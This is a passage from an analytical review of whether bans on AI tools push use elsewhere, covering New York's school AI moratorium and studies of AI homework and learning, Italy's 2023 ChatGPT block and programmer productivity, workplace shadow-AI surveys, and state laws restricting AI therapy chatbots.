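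New York will have trouble producing a better estimate because officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI the city's schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). A count of home use after the ban would be misleading because use is growing anyway. In the Understanding America Study, the share of teenagers using AI for schoolwork had risen from 55% to about two-thirds since the summer.

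Samuels hopes the ban will reduce home use too. He told Gould that parents should help keep pupils from doing schoolwork with AI, and that the city's phone ban had started useful conversations about managing children at home. Home use may fall in some families, which would be a diffusion of benefits. But parents can hardly enforce a rule against AI use they haven't noticed, and only 9% of the teenagers' parents in the Understanding America Study thought their child regularly used AI for schoolwork.

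### What AI homework does to learning

Whether displacement matters depends on what pupils lose or gain when they use AI on their own. The largest study of this, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), follows 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for up to 30 months. About 80% of the pupils had started using AI by June 2025. They chose their own tools, mostly consumer chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

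The researchers asked each pupil when they had first used AI, then compared the change in that pupil's results with the change among pupils who never used it. Before adoption, the two groups had nearly identical scores and trends. Six months or more after adoption, the AI users' homework scores were 18% higher, and each assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Their high school and college entrance exam scores fell more slowly, but after two years they were down 24% and 18% respectively.

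The losses were concentrated among pupils who appeared to hand their homework to the chatbot. Of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments faster than the quickest pupils without AI, and got high homework marks but poor exam results. AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI did about as well as them in exams. Losses also rose with use, from 5% for pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who reported five hours or more.

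These effects are very large, and there are two reasons to doubt their size. The first is that Strömberg and colleagues calculate that pupils saved only 5–6% of their weekly study time on homework. They suggest that homework is an unusually valuable form of practice, and that pupils who skip it also learn less in class. The second is that pupils may have taken up AI just as they were losing interest in school. The researchers reply that exam scores almost never fell so far among pupils without AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used it and any loss of interest would have lowered scores without AI use.

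The start dates are a further problem because pupils reported them from memory. One group in the analysis reported starting in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimated loss was already about 25% in early 2023, months before Doubao launched, and it is hard to see how chatbots could have done so much damage by then. Most pupils started much later, so the main result doesn't depend on these early users, but it is safer to trust the direction of the effect than its size.

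*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) found that ChatGPT's availability had almost no effect on American high school students' test scores. ChatGPT traffic fell every summer when schools closed, and a large dip suggests that much of an area's use was for education. The study compared test results in 2023 and 2024 across states with larger and smaller dips, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year.

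For each ten-percentage-point rise in school-year use relative to summer use, the share of high-school pupils who met the standard changed by roughly 0.05 points in maths, 0.03 in English and 0.13 in science. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. The same comparison for grades 3 to 8, where few pupils would have been using ChatGPT, also produced estimates close to zero. This makes it less likely that different rates of recovery from the pandemic were hiding an effect.

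The American result is reassuring about averages, but the study has no data on individual use, so it can't show what happened to the pupils who used ChatGPT most. The summer dip measures the share of ChatGPT use that was educational rather than the amount, and it includes college students. This measure also stopped working in 2025, when personal use grew so much that the dip disappeared. The study therefore covers only two early years and provides little evidence about pupils who have now had chatbots for most of their time in secondary school.

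The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the Chinese county's average exam score by only 3.4% by June 2024, because most pupils had not started using it or had started only recently. A loss of that size would be hard to detect by comparing American states. Using AI for homework probably does real harm to pupils who let the chatbot do the work and little to those who don't, so the average effect depends on how many pupils are in each group. Common Sense Media found that among teenagers who use AI, 63% get answers to their schoolwork from it, though only 25% hand in an answer unchanged.

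### Is supervised use any better?

The case for a ban also depends on how good the classroom tools were, and trials of AI tutoring have had mixed results. Strömberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others with about 1,000 Turkish high-school students, in which a tutor that could give direct answers improved practice scores but lowered results on a closed-book maths exam by 17%. This suggests that an AI tool can harm learning even when a school or researcher provides it. They also describe a Harvard trial by Kestin and others, in which physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Those students were highly motivated and much older than the pupils under New York's moratorium.

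Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* summarises a review in which the best results came from AI that supported human tutors, while the results for tutoring by AI alone were much less convincing. In two randomised trials, 40–47% of pupils never opened the AI platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. If pupils in New York used their classroom tools as little, the ban removed very little use that could have moved to the home.

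Nobody can work out a break-even rate for New York from this evidence, because the city hasn't named the 38 programs and outsiders can't judge whether most of them tutored pupils well, just gave them answers or were rarely used. If most were good tutors, the ban probably does harm even if no pupil switches to a chatbot at home. It probably does some good if most just gave answers, unless nearly all of that use moves to chatbots at home.

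### Protecting the school day

Many supporters of the bans would say this calculation misses the point. Mamdani argues that children need teachers and classmates, and have to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". A school can offer that for six or seven hours a day, whatever students do in the evening. If the aim is to keep AI from replacing teachers and discussion in class, students using AI at home doesn't defeat it.

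That defence is weaker for the other reason New York City Public Schools gives, that generative AI makes it easier for pupils to bypass thinking they need to do themselves. Pupils can do that just as well at home, and the Chinese results suggest that much of the damage happens during homework. A ban that doesn't cover homework, though it protects class time, doesn't protect the practice that is supposed to follow.

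Supporters also argue that restrictions can lead to better products. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group critical of AI in schools, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, hopes a moratorium will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools. New York is a large enough customer that its restrictions could plausibly influence companies. But the pressure falls on companies that sell to schools, and a pupil at home is more likely to use a general-purpose chatbot.

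### Lost guidance and unequal homes

Critics of the bans think school is the best place to learn to use AI, because a teacher can show pupils how to check an answer or ask for a hint instead of a solution. Mamdani accepts much of this for older students. When he announced the pilots and lessons, he said it would be irresponsible not to prepare teenagers for a world full of AI. The disagreement is largely about age, and some of his allies think the ban should cover older students as well. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that high-school students need the ban because teenagers are very vulnerable to the chatbots they use as a kind of therapy.

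How much guidance pupils lose under a ban depends on how much they were getting. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 27% of teenagers said a teacher had ever talked to them about what AI is and how it works. The other 73% would lose only the chance of such guidance. Los Angeles is an exception, since pupils there had to take a lesson before they could use AI. Hidalgo notes that New York's announcement describes no AI lessons below high school, so the oldest pupils under the full moratorium may get less teaching about chatbots than students a year ahead of them.

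Critics also fear that bans will widen the gap between children who get help using AI well at home and those who don't. Some parents can sit with a child and a chatbot and insist on an explanation, or pay for a good tutoring app. Others don't have time, or don't know that their child is using AI. There is some evidence that teenagers' use of AI differs with their parents' education. A survey described by Education Week (2026) found that public-school teenagers whose parents lack a four-year degree were more likely than their peers to use AI only to get answers. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026) also reports that teenagers without college-educated parents use AI less often and for fewer purposes.

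Using AI less often could protect these pupils, but using it only for answers could hurt them, so the gap could move either way. The Chinese data suggest that the gap in exam results would narrow, since the pupils with the highest scores before AI lost 24% and those with the lowest lost 16%. These figures compare pupils by earlier achievement, not family background, and a gap that narrows because the best pupils do worse isn't an improvement. But the figures do count against the assumption that unsupervised AI must hurt weaker pupils most.

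Pupils who already struggle may still be the most likely to switch. In a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, reported by Education Week (2026), 55% of AI users who found maths hard used AI for schoolwork every week, compared with 46% of those who didn't find it hard. If a school takes away a supervised tool, these pupils have the strongest reason to open a chatbot at home. Whether they then fall further behind depends on whether the school replaces the tool with a teacher's help, and neither city promised extra teachers in its announcement.

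## What do workers do when an AI tool is banned or blocked?

Many workers who lose an AI tool find another way to use one, though the evidence doesn't show how much of the lost use they replace. The best studies concern countries where ChatGPT became unavailable to everyone or was never offered. Evidence on employers' bans comes mostly from surveys, which tend to count staff who break a rule together with staff whose employer has none.

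### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to them. The block closed the consumer product to everyone in Italy, unlike a ban that applies only within an institution, so programmers who got round it were still using the consumer product. But the block shows what people do when they suddenly lose a tool they use for work, and researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries that had no block.

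In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of Italy's ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile became about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software, relative to users in the other two countries. Over the next three working days there was no clear difference. Italians who listed no organisation showed no clear effect at any point.

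The 50% drop is from a low base. Only about 2.4% of these users made a release on a typical day, so the ban lowered the daily chance of a release by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and other measures of coding output did not change significantly.

Italians looked for ways around the ChatGPT block. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and faded over the next three. Use of one part of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 10% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers spent a couple of days finding a workaround and then worked as before. The timing is consistent with that, but the search and Tor data cover all Italians, and nobody observed the programmers returning to ChatGPT.

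A year later the same researchers replaced the paper with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall effect on output in the first four working days of the ban, where the earlier paper had found a drop. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer reported problems. One possible explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 made coding mistakes that novices were slow to notice, so they worked better without it.

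Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including all four weeks of Italy's ban. Productivity, measured by counting new projects, code changes and requests to merge them, fell 6.4% in Italy relative to the comparison countries. It fell 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

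The ban's effect on inexperienced programmers remains unsettled because the conflict between the two studies is hard to explain. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days were too few to see the full effect, but their results for the first week alone look much the same. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly measured whether a user was active on a given day, but they got similar results when they measured how much each user did. The two teams did use different comparison countries and definitions of a novice.

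*Beyond Code* also tests whether developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not affect. If many had, productivity should have fallen less on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% on those projects and 8.5% on projects in other languages, a difference well within the margin of error. Bonabi and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no evidence of switching, although the difference is in the direction that switching would produce. Their check on VPNs is less convincing because it assumes that few people used them in the first week, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day.

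The 2025 results suggest that some Italian developers went without ChatGPT or used it less, since a 6.4% loss over four weeks would be surprising if they had all regained access within days. Neither team observed AI use directly, so we can't calculate what share of it continued.

Workplace rules may have made the Italian block harder to evade. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, which would mostly limit workarounds to private devices and home connections. An employer's own ban is easier to evade in one respect, because the product still works normally on an employee's phone. But the employee may risk dismissal, a risk that a freelance programmer evading the Italian block did not face.

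### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) found that scientists in those countries nevertheless used it more than scientists elsewhere. The paper estimates that by August 2023, about 22% of new papers from China showed signs of ChatGPT in their abstracts, compared with 11% from countries with legal access.

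The researchers detected ChatGPT use from vocabulary, because early versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". They took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. They then ran the classifier on preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. It flagged 2–4% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake, but these errors were not much more common in the restricted countries, so they can't explain the gap.

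Until early February 2023, when ChatGPT had no major rival, chatbot use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access to ChatGPT. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was higher in countries without access, by about 8 percentage points in biology and medicine and by 2 points in a sample dominated by computing, mathematics and physics. Some of the later use may have involved other chatbots, although China's lead was already visible before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the Chinese public after August 2023.

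The most obvious alternative explanation is greater demand. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language gain more from a tool that polishes English, so the restrictions may have reduced use in China even though it remained higher than in countries with legal access. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found higher use in the restricted ones. But more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this is close to a comparison of China with its neighbours. Scientists with legal access might also have used ChatGPT more for coding or analysis, which can't be detected from an abstract.

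The study is good evidence that a lot of use can continue despite a restriction, but much weaker evidence that the restriction had no effect. The researchers think use continued mainly because a market in resold accounts and intermediaries emerged soon after ChatGPT's launch. Scientists may also be unusually able and eager to find such services.

Conditions have changed since both natural experiments. OpenAI tightened its blocking of unsupported countries in July 2024, after the preprint data end, and Chinese users have since gained capable domestic chatbots, such as DeepSeek and Doubao. Italian programmers had few substitutes in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were available to them, but Bonabi and colleagues cite later EU launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. An employee whose company blocks one chatbot today can choose among many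 others, so use probably moves to another tool more easily than it did then.

### What the shadow AI figures count

Few of the many figures on shadow AI concern bans, and most come from companies with something to sell. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to employers, commissioned the British survey reported in its *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) ran a global survey. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, and Caldwell's (2026) *Shadow AI is the new shadow IT* reports one by the software company PagerDuty. Lichtenberg's (2025) Fortune article, *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, covers a much-quoted MIT study.

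Two other sources use records from corporate systems instead of asking people: Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools data from almost a hundred contributors, and the 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* by Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking apps.

| Source | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so weekly |
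| PagerDuty, 2026, in Caldwell | 1,250 professionals at companies with revenue above $500 million | 66% had used an AI tool at work that they believed their employer did not permit |
| Gartner, early 2026 | 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries | 88% of those with an employer's AI tool also used personal ones for work |
| Lenovo, December 2025 and January 2026, in HCAMag | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's oversight |
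| MIT, 2025, in Lichtenberg | Interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders | Staff at over 90% of companies used personal AI tools for work; 40% of companies had bought subscriptions |
| Verizon, late 2024 to late 2025 | AI users on corporate devices | 67% used non-corporate accounts |
| Netskope, October 2024 to October 2025 | AI users at its customers | 47% used personal AI apps, down from 78% a year earlier |

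These figures are easy to misread. The MIT study's 90% is a share of companies, so a firm with a handful of regular users counts as much as one where everybody uses ChatGPT. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly says that use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. In the report itself, 45% is the share of employees who regularly use AI, up from 15%, and it includes authorised use.

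Verizon's 67% also depends on treating every personal account as unauthorised, but some employers allow them. Caldwell describes Aditya Gaur, who works on client websites and pays privately for Gemini and Claude. Gaur's manager signed off on this, the personnel department approved a form, and IT carries out routine checks.

### A ban, no rule, or a poor tool

An employee may use a private chatbot because the employer has banned AI, because it has provided no AI tool, or because the approved tool is worse. The surveys mostly group these cases together, although only the first is evidence of what a ban does.

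PagerDuty's question comes closest to measuring defiance of a ban, because it asks about tools that people believed their employer did not permit. But it counts someone who broke the rule once the same as someone who breaks it daily. The 66% also doesn't measure how much those employees would have used AI if their employer had allowed it, so a ban that cut their use by 90% could produce the same figure.

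Caldwell's article on the website of the personnel software company Deel includes two stories about actual bans. In one, Christian Espinosa, who runs a cybersecurity firm, described a client that banned ChatGPT across its engineering teams and monitored compliance. About six weeks later, Espinosa's firm traced AI-written design documents to three engineers and concluded that the ban had made the use "invisible". That may be right, but we don't know how many of the engineers used ChatGPT before the ban, so we can't tell whether those three were among many who kept using it or the only ones who had not stopped.

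A regional healthcare organisation banned outside AI writing tools in its marketing and communications teams. According to the consultant who reviewed the case, every team member had found a workaround by the following Monday. A check six months later found signs of AI in 34 published pieces. The replacement that the organisation offered required three extra approval steps for each piece and crashed regularly, so it is hard to know whether the ban would have failed with a better replacement.

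Caldwell also mentions a study in *Computers & Security* of 433 office workers. Clearer security policies were associated with weaker intentions to get round the rules, and an overload of policies was associated with stronger ones. This suggests that how an employer writes a ban affects how much use moves to consumer products, though intentions are a rough guide to what people do.

Even without a ban, workers may use consumer AI tools because their employer provides none. In Microsoft's survey, 28% of employees said they used consumer tools partly because they had no approved option. In Lenovo's, 22% of AI users said their employer did not provide any AI tools. Ryan Michaels, a biotech researcher whom Caldwell interviewed, had no company tool and subscribed to Claude privately. Within two months, a manager noticed that Michaels was working faster but never asked how.

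Other employees have an approved tool but prefer their own. The most common reason in Microsoft's survey, at 41%, was that people were used to the consumer tool from their private lives. Some of Caldwell's interviewees complained that company tools were slow or heavily filtered. Ariana Rodriguez had no complaint about the employer's Copilot, but had built up thousands of conversations with a personal chatbot and did not want to start over.

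Whether a ban moves any of this use to consumer products depends on what staff were using before it. If an employee was using a private ChatGPT account on a work laptop and switches to a phone when the company blocks the site, the ban has displaced nothing, because the employee was already using a consumer product, though the employer can no longer see the use. A ban displaces use when a company withdraws a tool it supplied, or decides against supplying one because of a ban, and staff turn to private accounts instead. Many companies had no AI tool of their own when they first banned ChatGPT, so their bans may have hidden more use than they displaced.

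### Do approved tools replace private ones?

Gartner's 88% figure suggests that giving staff an approved AI tool does little to stop them using personal ones. A smaller Gartner survey of 574 Australians had similar results. Among those whose employers expected them to use AI, 85% had a company tool and 86% also used personal ones, to work faster or do more complex tasks (Gartner, 2026).

Netskope's records, by contrast, show a shift from personal AI apps to accounts managed by employers. In one year, the share of AI users with a managed account rose from 25% to 62%, while the share using personal apps fell from 78% to 47%. Only 9% used both. That is about one in seven of the people with a managed account, compared with nearly nine in ten in Gartner's global survey.

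Much of this difference probably comes from what each source can observe. Netskope would count someone who uses the company's Copilot at a desk and ChatGPT on a private phone as using only the approved tool, while Gartner's respondents could report both. Gartner's announcement also doesn't say how often respondents used personal tools, so its 88% may include people who open a personal chatbot once a month. That figure is more believable as the share of employees who sometimes use a personal tool than as the share who depend on one. Netskope's customers are also stricter than the average employer, since they have bought software to control what their staff do online.

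The number of people using personal AI apps rose by roughly 80% over the year, even though Netskope's figure for their share of users fell from 78% to 47%, because the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. For every 100 users at the start, 78 were on personal apps. A year later there were about 300 users, of whom about 141 were on personal apps. The totals don't show whether managed accounts attracted mainly new users, or whether many existing users switched to them while newcomers took up personal apps.

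Netskope also argues that blocking works. The number of generative AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the average organisation went from using six to only eight. Ninety percent of organisations block at least some of these apps. But most employees probably never wanted more than a few, and Netskope's data would not include anyone who opened a blocked app on a phone.

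Blocking one product is much milder than banning AI. About 43% of organisations block DeepSeek, for example. An employee who then switches to the company's own ChatGPT account is doing what the employer wanted.

### What is known about clinicians

General surveys of employees are a poor guide to what doctors, nurses and therapists do. Microsoft's survey included at least 100 people in health and social care, but the published results don't include a separate figure for them, and a figure from such a small sample would be only a rough estimate. The healthcare ban in Caldwell's article concerned marketing staff, who may never handle patient records.

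The American Psychological Association's figure covers any use of AI by psychologists, approved or not, and many psychologists run their own practices and have no employer to ask for approval.

To estimate how many clinicians use AI against their clinic's rules, a survey would have to ask whether the clinic had banned the tool, approved a different one or set no rule. It would also need to separate looking up a drug interaction from pasting in a patient's notes, because both may break the same rule but only pasting in notes exposes a patient's records.

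### Which harms grow on a personal account

Confidential information is usually at greater risk on a personal account. An employer that buys an AI service can negotiate how long the supplier keeps the data and whether the supplier may train models on it. The employer has no such agreement for an employee's personal account, and it cannot delete the conversations when the employee leaves. Someone like Rodriguez, with years of conversations in a personal chatbot account, may take a lot of the company's information to the next job.

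An employer also loses the audit trail, the record of who asked what and what the system answered. If a counsellor's private chatbot puts a mistake into a session note, the clinic cannot look up how it got there. Rafay Baloch, a security tester, told Caldwell that most monitoring stops working once an employee moves to a phone or a private internet connection. Monitoring can have gaps even on company computers. Baloch found that one company's system caught files staff uploaded to AI tools but missed text they entered directly.

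Factual errors don't necessarily become more common when workers switch to private accounts. The same model makes the same mistakes on a private account as on a company one, and a better private model may make fewer. Gaur stopped relying on a company tool after it broke the code of an important client's website. Secrecy can still let more errors through, because a manager who doesn't know that AI drafted a document has less reason to check it for invented facts.

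How much displacement it takes to defeat a ban therefore depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that confidential data are five times as likely to leak from a personal account as from a managed one, while errors are equally common on both. Banning the managed tool then increases leaks if more than a fifth of the use moves to personal accounts, but it reduces errors unless all of the use moves. Displacement is a much greater risk for a company that bans AI to protect its secrets than for one that bans it because the answers are unreliable.

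The size of the leak problem is uncertain. In Verizon's data, monitoring software flagged data going to generative AI tools 858,440 times, and the data was most often source code. Netskope reports that organisations average 223 data policy violations a month, of which 42% involved source code and 32% involved regulated data such as health or financial records. Netskope's count covers generative AI apps in general, so some violations may have happened on company accounts.

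Data policy violations doubled in a year while prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope suspects the true number of violations is higher, because half of organisations have no enforceable data policies for these apps and would not notice a leak. The rate may also have fallen because workers became more careful.

The average data breach cost $670,000 more at organisations with heavy shadow AI use than at those with little or none, according to IBM's 2025 figures, which Caldwell cites. Shadow AI did not necessarily cause the difference, because companies that cannot control which chatbots their staff use may well have weaker security in other ways.

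### The missing comparison between firms

None of these studies compares similar firms before and after some of them banned an AI tool. The Italian studies come closest in method, but they examine a national block on a product, not bans by individual firms. The surveys describe employees at a single point in time. Netskope follows its customers over a year but does not separate those that introduced a ban from the rest.

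The GitHub data could support at least part of such a comparison. Nearly half of the developers in *Beyond Code* listed a company on their profile, so researchers could track developers' output at firms that banned ChatGPT on a known date and compare it with output at similar firms without a ban. This would show whether the ban disrupted work, but not whether staff had moved to private accounts. To find that out, researchers would need the company's records of AI use on its own systems and confidential surveys of what the same employees did on their own devices before and after the ban.

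Choosing comparison firms would be difficult. Companies that ban AI probably handle more sensitive data than companies that don't, and their staff may already be more cautious. Many of these companies also introduce an approved tool at about the same time as the ban. To separate the effect of the ban from that of the approved tool, researchers would need some firms that banned outside tools without offering a replacement, and others that offered an approved tool without a ban.

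## Do bans on AI therapy send people to general-purpose chatbots?

State bans on AI therapy probably send some people to general-purpose chatbots, because the bans remove products marketed as therapy but leave ChatGPT available. These people are likely to be few compared with the many who already confided in ChatGPT before the bans. The risk also varies by state, because the laws that the press groups together as bans prohibit quite different things.

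### What the Illinois act forbids

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it. Besides scheduling, billing and note-taking, it lets therapists use AI to track progress in anonymised data and look for referrals, provided they take full responsibility for the results. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI for notes, progress tracking or referrals, the client must first agree in writing, knowing what the AI is for. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement.

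A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, produce treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved, or communicate therapeutically with clients. The definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, so a clinic's chatbot may not coach a client through a panic attack between sessions, even if the therapist reads the exchange the next morning. But the definition applies only in "a clinical or professional setting", so it doesn't cover someone using ChatGPT at home.

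The act's definition of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so these limits don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the same omission would bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which legislators surely didn't intend.

The act also bars any individual, corporation or entity from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the Illinois public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. An app maker therefore breaks the law by offering AI therapy to people in Illinois, even if it has no clinic or staff there.

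It is less clear whether OpenAI also breaks the act, which defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health and forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it. In *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) points out that many people treat ChatGPT as a therapist although OpenAI doesn't market it as one. Meditation apps and mood diaries raise the same question.

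On the broadest reading, all of these products are illegal in Illinois. But "provided to" suggests that the purpose of the service matters, and the act exempts publicly available self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy". A court might have to decide whether an interactive product counts as self-help material. The narrower reading seems more likely, and Gerke appears to share it.

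At least part of the gap is deliberate. Bob Morgan, who wrote the bill, promised that residents would keep "many helpful, therapeutic relaxation and calming apps", according to IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department. If some people switch from apps marketed as therapy to relaxation apps, the act is working roughly as Morgan intended.

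After a hearing, the department can fine a violator up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm done. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each product counts as one, the fine is trivial for a large AI company, but if each conversation does, a thousand conversations could lead to $10 million in fines.

### Which states really ban AI therapy?

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists five states that joined Illinois and Nevada, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) names the same seven. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), an app company's guide, lists six laws. It leaves out Colorado and Maine and includes Utah, which permits and regulates such chatbots.

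Based on the texts and legal summaries of these laws, five states appear to ban AI therapy: Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont. Tennessee and Colorado mainly restrict what companies may claim about a chatbot, although Colorado also restricts therapists.

| State and start date | May a company offer AI therapy on its own? | May a therapist let AI talk with clients therapeutically? |
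|---|---|---|
| Nevada, July 2025 | No, if the AI is "specifically programmed" for it | No |
| Illinois, August 2025 | No | No |
| Vermont, June 2026 | No | Yes, if the therapist reviews and approves the service |
| Rhode Island, June 2026 | No | Apparently, with an established relationship and the client's consent |
| Tennessee, July 2026 | Yes, if it doesn't present the AI as a qualified professional | Yes |
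| Maine, July 2026 | No | No |
| Colorado, August 2026 | Yes, if it doesn't present the AI as psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed professional | Yes, in a live session with the therapist taking part |

Nevada's law leaves the most obvious opening for general-purpose chatbots. It forbids companies to offer AI designed to provide professional mental health care, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada passes law limiting AI use for mental and behavioral healthcare* (2025). But the text quoted in NASW Nevada's *AI regulation in Nevada* covers only systems "specifically programmed" for such care, and ChatGPT was built for general use. A separate clause forbids companies to suggest that their AI can provide mental health care, so a general-purpose chatbot that claimed to be a counsellor could still get its maker into legal trouble. *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (Adams, 2025) reports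 that public schools also may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers, though they may use it to manage those staff members' records and appointments.

Maine followed the Illinois model most closely. Its governor signed the bill on April 13, 2026 (Maine Legislature, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) says it bars anyone from offering therapy that a licensed professional does not deliver, and another firm, Orrick, reports that therapists may use AI only for administrative and supplementary support. While the bill was in committee, Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used* said it would prevent chatbots "such as ChatGPT" from replacing live therapists. But the bill regulates people who offer therapy and does not limit what a patient may ask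 ChatGPT.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) differs from the Illinois law on the point that matters most for displacement, although much of the wording matches and Moen describes its structure as an almost word-for-word copy. It forbids therapeutic communication between AI and a client unless the client consents and has "an established relationship" with a therapist. If both conditions are met, a therapist can apparently let a chatbot talk with the client. Legislators also dropped "improve" from the definition of therapy, which makes a calming app easier to defend. A state health office can investigate a company that offers AI therapy, but the act's own penalties cover only breaches of confidentiality.

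Rhode Island's act also covers clients who use chatbots on their own. If a client mentions one, the therapist may discuss it and give advice, but is then responsible for monitoring the client's safety and intervening when necessary. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) predicts that this will be hard to put into practice because the act doesn't define adequate monitoring. A cautious therapist might therefore decide not to ask clients whether they use chatbots.

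The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) may not cover a chatbot that comforts someone all night without diagnosing them or deciding on treatment. The act applies only to services that work through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and it defines a therapeutic decision as a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. In other respects it appears to be the toughest state law on companies, because it has no exemption for self-help products and lets private parties sue.

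LexBlog (2026) reports that Tennessee's law forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". An AI therapy app can keep operating in the state if its maker drops that claim.

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* included a general ban on offering psychotherapy without a professional, according to the bill's summary. Legislators left that ban out of the final law, *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services*. The law bars companies from presenting AI as psychotherapy, as equivalent to a licensed professional or as confidential in the way that therapy is. This rule covers what a chatbot tells users as well as its advertising, so a general-purpose chatbot that claimed to be a psychotherapist would seem to break it.

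Therapists in Colorado may also recommend apps for journaling, mood tracking or therapeutic homework, as long as the apps disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care and don't diagnose or treat disorders. These apps are also exempt from the rules for companies. Read literally, the exemption covers the rule against misleading promises of confidentiality, though general consumer law would still apply.

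Utah, which acted before any of these states, requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks, according to Moen. Companies can't target ads based on what users type. Because the law doesn't ban these chatbots, people have little reason to switch to general-purpose ones unless compliance costs drive companies away.

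California nearly joined the states with bans. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported in September that Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 903 to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

A client in Illinois, Nevada or Maine can therefore lose both a therapist's chatbot and a standalone therapy app. In Rhode Island and Vermont, a client can lose the app but keep the therapist's chatbot. In Colorado, Tennessee and Utah, both can remain available if the companies are careful about what they claim. The risk that clients will turn to general-purpose chatbots instead should be highest in the first three states and lowest in the last three.

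### Where did Ash's users go?

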